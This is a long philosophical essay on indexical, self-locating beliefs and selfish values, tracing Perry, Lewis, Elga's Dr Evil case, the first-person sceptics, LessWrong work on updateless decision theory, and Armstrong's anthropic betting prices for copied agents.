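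An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry calls these indexicals essential because an explanation of what someone does can fail without them. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may sit in his office at noon until he realizes it is starting now. To solve this problem, Perry separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that people express with "I am making a mess". Shoppers in that state all check their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person.

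### Two gods who don't know which god they are

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which possible world they live in, so they know every fact about it, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something even though he already knew every fact about the world.

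Some philosophers would say that the god still doesn't know which possible world is his. They believe in a second world exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places. Lewis grants this second world for the sake of argument and supposes the god knows he isn't in it. Even then, the god doesn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he is on.

Lewis extends the point to desire. The two gods find their world very good and want to live in exactly that world, but neither much cares which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting the world to be any different. An indexically selfish agent has desires of this kind.

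### Utility for centred worlds

Lewis finds a way to represent such wants in the work of W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Our cat wants to be the first and fears being the second, so we can't say whether it wants such a world until we know which cat it would be. Quine suggested marking a point in the world. Lewis notes that we could mark an inhabitant instead, so that a centred world is a pair (w, i) of a possible world w and an inhabitant i of that world.

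If agents have beliefs and desires about centred worlds, Lewis thinks that very little in decision theory has to change. The agent has a centred utility function u(w, i), which measures how much she wants to be i in w, and her expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(w, i) × u(w, i)

The sum runs over all centred worlds. P_A(w, i) is the probability, supposing she does A, that w is the actual world and she is i.

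Lewis's example, borrowed from Perry, is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has read about two lost amnesiacs and worked out that he is one of them. The one in the Stanford library has to go downstairs to get out, and the one in the Widener library has to go upstairs. If escaping has utility 1, staying lost has utility 0, and Lingens gives probability p to being at Stanford, then going down has expected utility p and going up has expected utility 1 − p. If both men go down, the Stanford man escapes and the Widener man stays lost, so the same world has utility 1 for Lingens when centered on the Stanford man and 0 when centered on the Widener man.

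Although Lewis doesn't remark on it, his Lingens is indexically selfish, since Lewis counts an outcome as good whenever Lingens gets out, even if the other man stays lost. A kinder Lingens might want both men to escape. He would still need p to decide which way to go, but he would assign a world the same utility whoever was at its center. So a belief about who one is can matter even to an unselfish agent.

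The formula can represent all three kinds of value. For an indexically selfish agent, u(w, i) is how well things go for i in w. For an agent who is selfish towards a fixed person, it is how well things go for that person in w, whoever i is. For an impartial agent, it is how well things go for everyone in w. Only indexical selfishness needs the center, because the other two kinds of value give u(w, i) the same value for every i in w.

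Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, including centred worlds. At a given moment, an indexically selfish agent has one utility function u and one set of probabilities, so ranking her options by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Savage's requirement that an outcome's value not depend on the state is also no longer a problem, because the outcome now includes who she is. Anyone who calls her incoherent must therefore be objecting to something other than her preferences at that moment.

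Yet two agents with the same orderly function can want opposite things. Take the two copies with one bar of chocolate. Both have this utility function:

| | With the left-hand copy at the center | With the right-hand copy at the center |
|---|---|---|
| The left-hand copy eats the chocolate | 1 | 0 |
| The right-hand copy eats the chocolate | 0 | 1 |

Suppose neither copy knows which one she is, and each thinks the two possibilities equally likely. Each row is worth 1/2 to each of them, so they have no reason to disagree. If they look around and find out, the left-hand copy wants the first row and the right-hand copy wants the second. They now disagree because each has learned where she is in the world, though neither has changed her values or made a mistake about what the world is like.

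Two people can have the same desire but need different outcomes to satisfy it. Beliefs work the same way. Lewis discusses Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, so in one sense the two men believe the same thing, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Perry would rather say that they are in the same state but believe different things. Lewis concedes that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objects only that it is more complicated. Under either scheme, the copies can't both have the chocolate.

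Adding a time to the center gives a triple (w, i, t), and the same thing can then happen within one life. While writing the paper, Lewis was looking forward to sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over" about a round of graduate admissions. His earlier selves wanted the chore to be over just as much, but they were still doing it. If a person cares only about her present pleasure, her Monday self and her Saturday self share one function u(w, i, t) but disagree about which evening should have the better dinner. Sidgwick's question to the egoist was, in effect, why u should depend on i but not on t. The formula applies to one moment at a time, so it can't be used to answer that question. Nor can it be used to settle whether a selfish agent who expects to be copied would want to stay selfish, which people argued about from 2009 to 2011.

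### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup always has experiences indistinguishable from Dr Evil's and is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders in the next ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

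Nobody has threatened Dr Evil himself, and before the message arrives he might reason that he can ignore any duplicates because he doesn't care what happens to them. Elga thinks this is a mistake because, once Dr Evil has read the message, he can't be sure he isn't Dup. His memories of growing up as an evil mastermind don't rule this out, since Dup has them too.

Some illustrative numbers show what the verdict depends on. Suppose that launching the bomb is worth 10 to Dr Evil, torture is worth −100 to whoever suffers it, and everything else is worth 0. Let q be the reader's credence that he is Dup. If he cares only about himself, surrendering is worth 0 and refusing is worth

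10(1 − q) − 100q

When he is certain that he is Dr Evil, q is 0 and refusing is worth 10. At q = 1/2, refusing is worth −45, so he should surrender, as he should whenever q is above 1/11.

His credence alone isn't enough to make him surrender. Suppose he is selfish towards a fixed person, the man who grew up as Dr Evil. Then Dup's torture doesn't matter to him. Refusing is worth 10(1 − q) more to him than surrendering, which is positive unless he is certain that he is Dup. Even at q = 0.99 he refuses, and is almost certainly tortured to protect another man's bomb. The threat works only if he wants to avoid torture whoever he turns out to be.

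If a villain cares about Dr Evil and Dup equally, his choice can depend on whether he follows CDT or EDT. Under CDT, he makes the same calculation as the indexically selfish villain, because his act affects only Dr Evil's launch if he is Dr Evil and only Dup's torture if he is Dup. Under EDT, his refusal is evidence that the other man will refuse too. If that evidence is conclusive, refusing is worth 10 − 100 = −90 whatever q is, so he surrenders even if he is certain that he is Dr Evil. The indexically selfish villain makes the same choice under both rules, because he doesn't care what the other man does.

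Elga is uncomfortable with what his view implies. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each due for torture if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains due for torture if they refused, and Dr Evil with millions. It seems absurd for the fate of the Earth to depend on who has more brains in vats. A villain devoted to the original Dr Evil would avoid this contest, because he could ignore all the brains.

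### Should he divide his credence equally?

Elga claims that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil. He derives this from a general principle, which he calls Indifference. If two centred worlds share the same possible world, and the people at their centers can't tell their situations apart, they deserve equal credence. (The principle doesn't imply that you should be 50% confident that you are a brain in a vat, because the possible world in which you are one is usually a different world from the one you believe you live in.)

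In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should be 10%, and should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al. More controversially, he argues that it should also stay at 10% if Al learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

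These claims fix all four probabilities. Heads-and-Al has probability 10% given that either it or tails-and-Al is true, and also 10% given that either it or tails-and-duplicate is true, so the two tails cases must be equally likely. Tails has probability 90%, so each gets 45%. Heads-and-Al must then get 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al, the sum of 5% for heads-and-Al and 45% for tails-and-Al.

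To support the controversial claim, Elga changes the story so that Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other man stays in a coma. If the man who wakes trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al knew beforehand that whoever woke would have those memories, so having them is no evidence about the coin. Elga concludes that the waking man's credence in heads should stay at 10%.

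In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson objects that this confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has comparable reason to put an exact probability on a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that whether one is the duplicate is uncertain in the same way as the attack, and that ignorance alone shouldn't produce an exact number. He would represent Al's credence by a range, which could be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. The range should be the same for "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate", to respect the symmetry between them.

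He answers the coma case with an example about a horse race. Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die and bet on the horse with that number, and she knows nothing about the six horses. She gives a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on two. When she hears that Mack won, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Since she has no exact probability for horse two winning, she no longer has one for the die. In the same way, the man who wakes from Elga's experiment learns that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. He has no reason to raise or lower his 10% credence in heads, but that doesn't give him a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

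Weatherson also tests Indifference on infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of them, Morgan, must give every number the same probability, which can only be zero. Yet she is certain that she has some number, and infinitely many zeros don't add to one. This breaks countable additivity, a rule of probability that most theorists accept. Weatherson doesn't claim this refutes Elga, since the mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already rejected the rule because it forbids an even distribution over the whole numbers. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo 2021) also criticizes Elga's attempt to derive the credences from his thought experiments.

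Weatherson's objection to exact credences is persuasive, but Dr Evil may still have to surrender. With the numbers above, he should surrender if q is over 1/11, as every value between 0.2 and 0.8 is. Only a very wide range, such as 0 to 1, leaves it unclear whether he should. Exact credences matter more when the agent must accept or refuse a bet at particular odds, and from 2011 to 2014 people disputed how a selfish agent should bet when it may have copies.

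### Sceptics about the first person

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that "I" has any special role in action. *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) argues for this, and *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) adds further examples. In one of their examples, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. Most philosophers would explain this by his belief that he himself is about to be shot. Cappelen and Dever instead say that he ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table.

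A bystander might have the same beliefs and desires but not duck. Cappelen and Dever suggest that every agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. François's inventory includes François's ducking and the bystander's doesn't, so the bystander's intention has no effect. They offer this as a way action could work, not as an account of how people act. They also imagine a helpful god who moves François under the table as soon as he has the impersonal beliefs and desires, and a chief executive whose assistants monitor his brain and carry out whatever he intends. Their opponents claim that an explanation of action must be incomplete without a first-person attitude, so one possible counterexample would refute them.

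The other main sceptical work is Magidor's *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). The three sceptics hold that the examples give us no reason to revise traditional theories of what people believe and want. García-Carpintero defends first-person attitudes against them in *The philosophical significance of the De Se*. He thinks we have to give up one of two traditional assumptions about the contents that explain action, either that different people can share them or that they are true or false absolutely. If both copies in the chocolate example want the same thing, for instance, it can't be simply true or false of the world, because it would then come true for both of them or for neither. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

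The supermarket is also a difficult case for the inventory model. Perry wanted the messy shopper to fix the sack, and he could fix it himself, so the right action was in his inventory on every lap of the counter. Cappelen and Dever say that an agent acts when he notices a match between an intention and his inventory. But for Perry, noticing this match would have been very much like noticing that he was the messy shopper. A helpful god could have made him fix the sack without his noticing anything, but without such help he kept walking. The sceptics may well be right that some possible agents could manage without "I", but it is harder to believe that people do.

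Even if action doesn't require first-person attitudes, an agent could still have them and be indexically selfish. The sceptics' argument would only rule out defending indexical selfishness on the grounds that no agent can do without it. In their explanation, François is selfish towards a fixed person and still gets under the table in time.

In their more ambitious 2013 book, Cappelen and Dever aimed to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". If there are no distinctively first-person desires, every selfish agent must want good things for some particular person, and utilities for ordinary worlds are enough. The two copies might then agree, because both want the original to have the chocolate. Or each might want a different person to have it, and they would compete as two strangers would, with different utility functions. The first option would make Dup content to suffer torture for Dr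 Evil's bomb even after he learned that he was Dup, which few people would expect of a selfish man. On the second option, the conflict between you tonight and tomorrow's chooser would be due to an ordinary change of values.

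## 2009 to 2011: the argument that a selfish agent facing copying would change itself

A program that expects its values to change could prevent this by rewriting its own code, whereas a person could do little about it. Between 2009 and 2011, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed what a selfish program of this kind would do if someone was about to copy it. One answer, from the comments on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, is that it would turn itself into another kind of agent. Dai had already proposed a decision theory in which agents cannot have the kind of selfishness that causes this problem.

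### A utility function without "me"

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what became updateless decision theory (UDT), Dai asks readers to imagine being a decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Every program that runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on X gets the same output Y. Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so it considers a list of candidates. Each candidate's execution history is a complete record of how it runs, which for a universe means a complete history of the world.

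McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning Y on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a list of execution histories, one for each candidate program, and the sum runs over all such lists. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it would work. U(E) is the utility of E. The algorithm returns the Y with the highest sum.

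In Lewis's formula for centred worlds, utility depended on a world and on who the agent is in it. Here it depends only on E. Everything the agent knows about who it is must be in X, which appears in M but not in U. What the agent sees can therefore change its view of what its output would bring about, but not its view of how good any history is. If one copy receives the input "left" and the other receives "right", they may return different outputs, but they rank histories in the same way. The programmer can make U favor the left-hand copy to any degree, but the right-hand copy will then favor the left-hand copy to the same degree.

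In a later version, UDT1.1, the agent picks the function f from inputs to outputs that has the highest value of Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then looks up the output for the input it receives. This helps copies who need to do different things, such as leaving by different doors. It also lets the agent finish evaluating before it has any evidence about which copy it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the idea as "You're all your copies at once", at least until you learn which one you are.

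### The counterfactual mugging

An agent who follows UDT also keeps caring about histories that its evidence has ruled out. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the standard illustration. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you get nothing for paying.

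Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. But an agent who updates on what she observes will refuse after tails, because her probability for tails has risen from 1/2 to 1, which makes paying worth −$100 and refusing worth $0. If she had known about the offer in advance, she would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega, so paying would be cheaper after tails.

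An agent who follows UDT pays without a contract. The input "tails" identifies which output it is choosing, but the agent still gives weight to the histories where the coin lands heads, because the same output determines what Omega predicts in them. If Omega's prediction is right with probability p, paying is worth $5,000p − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

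One commenter tried to make paying seem more natural with an example. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Other readers agreed that you owe Bob the money, even though the ticket is now worthless. But another commenter pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and this probably explains most of the intuition.

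Another commenter imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet only one of the two, and q is the chance that it is the second, refusing is worth $10,000q and paying is worth $4,950(1 − q). Refusing is better if q is above about 0.33. The advice therefore depends on the probabilities you had before anyone made you an offer, though this doesn't show that paying is wrong when you expect only Omega. An agent who follows UDT has to get these probabilities right because it never revises them.

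### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's 2011 post uses the mugging to test three ways of building a selfish agent.

In the perception design, utility depends only on what the agent perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable process that could be generating its inputs and acts to get the most reward. The design seems natural for an animal. One commenter pointed out that people feel only their own pleasures and pains because they are connected only to their own nervous systems. But the design doesn't fit every human want. Another commenter gave the example of caring how many ducks are in a pond near one's childhood home. A drug that made someone perceive a lot of ducks wouldn't satisfy that want.

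In the fixed-description design, utility depends on the world, and the utility function contains a detailed description of the agent from the start. This is selfishness towards a fixed person, which is compatible with UDT.

In the narrowing design, utility depends on the world but changes as the agent learns. Dai supposes that the agent starts out caring about everyone, but with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one, so it soon cares only about itself.

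Dai finds the perception and narrowing designs reflectively inconsistent because both kinds of agent refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails, though before the toss they would have wanted to become agents who pay. Once the perception agent sees tails, it has no future in which it perceives the $10,000. The narrowing agent stops caring about the person who would have seen heads. The fixed-description agent avoids this problem because the person it cares about is in the heads histories too. Dai objects to this design because newborn humans have no such description. He thinks people may have begun with one of the other designs and then changed themselves into fixed-description agents.

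A reply in the comments makes that change seem fairly ordinary. On this account, an infant first forms the concept of a person and applies it to itself and to others. It then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates, depending on how strongly it catches other people's feelings. If this is right, a child could acquire the description after birth without ever deciding to modify its values. But learning to recognize yourself doesn't determine which copy your concern for yourself would apply to if someone copied you.

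Commenters also argued about whether AIXI would refuse to pay. AIXI considers only computable processes but isn't computable itself, so it can't correctly represent a copy of itself or Omega's prediction of what it will do. One reply replaced it with a simpler agent that gives probability 1/2 to each of two environments, one for each side of the coin. When this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment probability 1 and refuses to pay. That refusal is enough for Dai's argument, which doesn't depend on the details of AIXI.

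Another reason the mugging is a poor test of selfishness is that an agent who updates, and who wants money only for famine relief, would refuse to pay just as a miser would. After tails, she believes that paying will cost famine relief $100 and gain it nothing. One commenter complained that Dai seemed to use "selfish" to mean "not updateless". Dai answered that he meant the failure to be updateless as an explanation of selfishness, not a definition. Even as an explanation it is incomplete, because many unselfish people would refuse Omega too.

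### The copying case in numbers

The copying case arose when a commenter doubted that the mugging has a right answer and asked whether there was any other objection to the perception design. In this case, someone is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards one of the two people, the chooser, can either take 1 unit of pleasure or give the other 2 units. Before the copying, the egoist thinks she has an even chance of being either person.

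| | Chooser takes 1 | Chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the egoist before copying | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Value to the chooser afterwards | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the other person afterwards | 0 | 2 |

Before copying, she wants the chooser to give, but once she knows she is the chooser, she wants to take. She would therefore like to change her values before the machine runs, so she lacks reflective consistency.

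This case is a better test than the mugging. An impartial agent values taking at 1 and giving at 2, both before and after copying, so she gives whether or not she updates. The case also needs no predictor. The other person exists and actually gets the 2 units, whereas nobody gets Omega's $10,000 if the coin lands tails. CDT and EDT also agree about what the chooser should do, because only one person acts and her act is evidence only of its effects.

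The LessWrong discussion stops at the claim that the egoist would want to change herself. The prices that follow extend the case and are not Dai's. They assume that people can pay one another in units of pleasure.

Without a contract, the chooser takes, which is worth 0.5 to the egoist beforehand. A contract that forces the chooser to give raises this to 1, so the egoist would pay up to 0.5 for it. Under the contract the chooser gets nothing, but she would get 1 if released, so she would pay up to 1 to get out of it.

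A trader could sell the egoist the contract for 0.4, wait until after the copying, and sell the chooser a release for 0.9. The chooser then takes her 1 unit and is left with 0.1, and the trader has made 1.3. Without the trader, the egoist would have kept her 0.4 and the chooser would have had a whole unit, so both are worse off. The other person gets nothing in either case.

The trader relies on the egoist not foreseeing this. If she expects the chooser to buy a release, the contract is worth nothing to her and she won't buy it. If she can get a contract that nobody can cancel, she pays at most 0.5 for something worth 0.5 to her, and the trader has nothing more to sell. So the reversal doesn't make a careful egoist lose money repeatedly, but she must either pay for an unbreakable contract or accept an outcome she considers only half as good as the alternative.

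Changing her values would be cheaper. If she makes herself care equally about both people who wake, the chooser will value taking at 1 and giving at 2, so she will give willingly and won't pay anyone for a release. The egoist can remain indifferent to everyone else, so she doesn't have to become a general altruist.

The two people could also solve the problem while staying selfish, if the other person offered the chooser 1.5 of the 2 units. The chooser would get 1.5 rather than 1, and the other person would get 0.5 rather than nothing. But once the other person has the 2 units, she has no selfish reason to hand any over, so the chooser needs some way of enforcing the deal. If the copies can make binding agreements, the egoist has much less reason to change her values beforehand.

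### The even chance

The figures of 0.5 and 1 depend on the egoist regarding both people equally as her future, which the definition of selfishness does not require. If she puts weight w on the chooser's pleasure and 1 − w on the other person's, taking is worth w to her and giving is worth 2(1 − w), so she wants the chooser to give only if w is below 2/3.

Suppose the machine leaves the original body in bed and builds the copy next door, the original will be the chooser, and the egoist thinks only the original will be her. Then w is 1. Taking is worth 1 to her and giving is worth 0, the same as for the chooser afterwards, so her preference no longer reverses and she has no reason to change her values.

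If the copy will be the chooser, and the egoist still thinks that only the original will be her, then w is 0, giving is worth 2 to her, and she would be glad to force the copy to give. But this isn't a preference reversal, because she doesn't regard the copy as her later self. She wants a benefit that someone else controls, as most selfish people often do.

The even chance is easiest to defend when the copying is symmetrical, as in Parfit's fission case. If each resulting person is related to the egoist in the same way, it would be arbitrary to care about only one of them. But even in this case, a reductionist denies that there is a further fact about which person she will be, so "an even chance" is an odd phrase for her to use. She could say instead that she has full reason to care about each. Taking is then worth 1 and giving 2, so she still wants the chooser to give, but she would pay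 up to 1 for the contract rather than 0.5.

Someone who agrees with Chisholm that there must be a definite answer can take the phrase literally. She expects to be one of the two people but can't find out which, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. Her figures are 0.5 and 1, and she has the same reversal. The argument therefore works for people with opposite views of personal identity. It fails for people who are confident that only the original will be them. There may be many such people, since many philosophers think that a teletransporter kills its passenger.

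### Freeze, rewind or keep

According to Dai, agents whose selfish values narrow as they learn could freeze their current values, restore the values they had at some earlier time, or keep both their current values and the rule that changes them.

He expects an AI to turn itself into a fixed-description agent with a permanent copy of its current values. It would judge its decision rule by that same rule, and its current values are best served if its later selves keep them. The result depends heavily on when it makes this change. If the egoist fixes her values before the copying, both people who wake care about both of them, and the chooser gives. If the chooser fixes hers the next morning, she permanently cares about the chooser alone, so she takes. If the other person does the same, their conflict becomes permanent.

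This assumes that the frozen agent would stay frozen, which is not trivial to prove. Earlier researchers studied agents that had to prove their actions would meet some goal, but ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a logical system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT, and sketch conditions under which these agents keep their properties over time.

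One commenter suggested that an agent could treat "selfishness" as a goal it knows only incompletely, and learn more from each observation about which person the goal refers to. It wouldn't freeze the goal, because that would lock in its current best guess. The commenter thought this turned the narrowing design back into the fixed-description design. That may be right for an amnesiac who is finding out who he has been. But before a symmetrical division there may be nothing to find out, and afterwards each resulting person would conclude that the goal had always referred to her.

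Dai thinks humans don't have to judge their values by those same values. They also use something he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he admits is mysterious. A person might decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and go back to her earlier ones. The chooser who goes back to last night's values gives the 2 units. By her present values, she loses 1 unit and gains nothing by doing this, so her reason for doing it must come from something other than those values.

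It is also unclear how far back she should rewind her values. Dai says that rewinding them to before your first observation makes you no longer selfish. But he stipulated that the narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone, so this result is built in. An agent that started out caring about its family would go back to caring about its family. A newborn baby doesn't care equally about everyone on earth, so a human who tried to rewind that far would have no such values to go back to.

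The remaining option is to keep the "irrational" rule. Dai suggests that people might justify this by saying they value having a decision theory that isn't too alien. A better defense may be that wanting to bind one's later self doesn't show that anything is wrong, which is close to DiGiovanni's position in *Against dynamic consistency*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* distinguishes agents with continuing large-scale concerns, which a series of choices can serve badly, from agents who change so much that they have no such concerns left, and for whom inconsistency over time may be inevitable. An egoist with a single future is usually the first kind of agent. After copying, her concern for both people would count as continuing only if the chooser still had it, and an indexically selfish chooser doesn't.

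Dai did not say which option is right. He concluded only that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism does. In 2023 he still listed indexical values as an open problem.

### "My child" and other phrases with "my"

Philosophers call a value agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Selfishness and special care for one's own child are both examples. If copying undermines one agent-relative value, one might expect it to undermine them all.

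Suppose someone copies a mother but not her daughter. Both copies care about the same girl. If one of them can give the girl either 1 unit or 2, she gives 2, and everyone is pleased, including the mother before the copying. Her love is agent-relative, since other parents care about their own children, but copying causes no reversal because "my child" still refers to the same girl.

Suppose the machine copies the whole household. One of the two mothers can give either 1 unit to the daughter beside her or 2 units to the daughter in the other house. Before the copying, the mother values these options at 0.5 and 1 if she regards both households equally as her future. Afterwards, the mother who chooses values them at 1 and 0 if she cares only about the daughter beside her. This is the egoist's problem with the same numbers, even though nobody in it is selfish.

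Moral scruples can reverse in the same way. Suppose you care about not lying yourself, rather than about how much lying there is in the world. After the copying, the chooser can tell one lie to stop the other person from telling two. Beforehand, you expect to tell half a lie on average if the chooser lies and one if she doesn't, so you want her to lie. But the chooser cares only about her own lies, so she refuses.

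In each of these cases, what the chooser wants includes an indexical, such as "I" or "my". An egoist who cares about the left-hand person by description has no reversal, while a devoted mother may have one. This matters for Dai's options because a rule for repairing selfishness would also apply to the mother. Freezing her values before the copying would leave both mothers caring about both girls, which she might well welcome. But returning her values to a starting point of equal concern for everyone would remove her special love for her daughter along with her selfishness.

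## 2011 to 2014: what a selfish agent should bet when it may have been copied

An egoist who is about to be copied can decide in advance what she wants her copies to do. Nobody can do this in the incubator problem, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because nobody exists before the machine creates them. The machine, in an otherwise empty world, tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails. Each person wakes in one of two indistinguishable cells and can't tell whether anyone is in the other. Each may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If a person values every extra dollar equally, what is the most she should pay for the ticket?

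The usual answers are 1/2 and 2/3 of a dollar, and they seem to depend on how likely tails is. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person keeps the coin's ordinary odds and then treats herself as a random member of whichever world is actual, so tails has probability 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats herself as a random choice from all the people she might be. There is one such person if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so tails has probability 2/3. Elga's principle of Indifference doesn't decide between these assumptions, because it compares only people in the same possible world.

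### A price without a probability

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, tried to find the right price without settling the probability first. A series of LessWrong posts from November 2011, including *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), presented his approach. In a later version, Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that a probability for tails isn't enough to determine what someone should pay. It also matters whether she takes into account that an identical person in the other cell will do whatever she does. CDT tells her to ignore the other purchase, since she doesn't cause it, and EDT tells her to count it. For someone who wants people to have as much money as possible in total, the highest prices are:

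| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Tails has probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tails has probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

If she pays up to 2/3, she could hold either view of the probability.

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the coin's ordinary odds, the agent's values and the fact that identical people choose alike. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions two agents could jointly reach, such as "we will both buy or both refuse". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Identical people choose alike whatever they believe, so "we will choose alike" is self-confirming for them and "we will choose differently" is not. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that assumption. Armstrong regards ADT as a version of UDT and FDT for problems about who one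 is.

A total utilitarian wants the sum of everyone's welfare to be as high as possible. If everyone who wakes pays x, one person loses x on heads and two people gain 1 − x each on tails:

0.5(−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

This is positive if x is below 2/3. An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people, so the second gain on tails adds nothing:

0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x

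She pays up to 1/2. The two utilitarians assign the same probability to tails but bet as if they disagreed about it.

Armstrong justifies these prices by starting with someone who exists before the toss and will later have one or two successors. She would want her successors to follow them, and she could commit them to doing so. He then argues that a problem's history makes no difference if the people, choices and consequences are the same, so people from the incubator should pay the same prices. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, Beluga (2014) reaches the same figures by imagining a benevolent machine that programs a maximum price into the people it creates.

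The average utilitarian's highest price is 1/2 only because there is no one outside the experiment. If she also cares about n outsiders, each ticket changes the average by less, and her highest price becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 4/7 with one outsider and about 0.66 with a hundred. When n is large, she bets almost exactly as a total utilitarian does.

### The selfish person as an average utilitarian

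Neither justification works for selfish people. Someone can't commit her successors to a plan if they don't share her aims, and a benevolent machine can't adopt the aims of two people who want different things. Armstrong therefore relied on a further principle, that agents should decide the same way in two problems if both have the same possible linked decisions and each decision gives every agent the same utility in both. A selfish person who buys a ticket for x loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. An average utilitarian loses and gains the same amounts, so in 2011 Armstrong concluded that the selfish person should also pay up to 1/2.

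Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone told a selfish person that she was in Room 1, where the machine puts the only person if the coin lands heads, and offered her a ticket that paid $1 on heads. Before hearing this, she would think that on tails she had only an even chance of being the buyer. If the ticket costs x dollars, a plan to buy in Room 1 is worth 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x/2) = 0.5 − 0.75x, so she would plan to pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, buying is worth 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x) = 0.5 − x, so she will pay only up to half a dollar. She would therefore plan to buy a 60-cent ticket but refuse it after learning which room she is in.

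Armstrong accepted this result. He explained that the news changes her utilities as well as her information, because she stops averaging over the two rooms and cares only about Room 1. Her preferences reverse, as they do in the copying case, and he acknowledged that someone might exploit this to take her money.

Dai also imagined tossing a coin, telling 99 out of 100 people how it landed and telling the other person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But suppose a selfish person averages only over the people who might be her, meaning those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, their average gain is 1 − x on heads, while on tails only one person heard "heads", and she loses x. Giving heads and tails equal weight, a selfish person would pay up to 50 cents, the same as if she had heard nothing.

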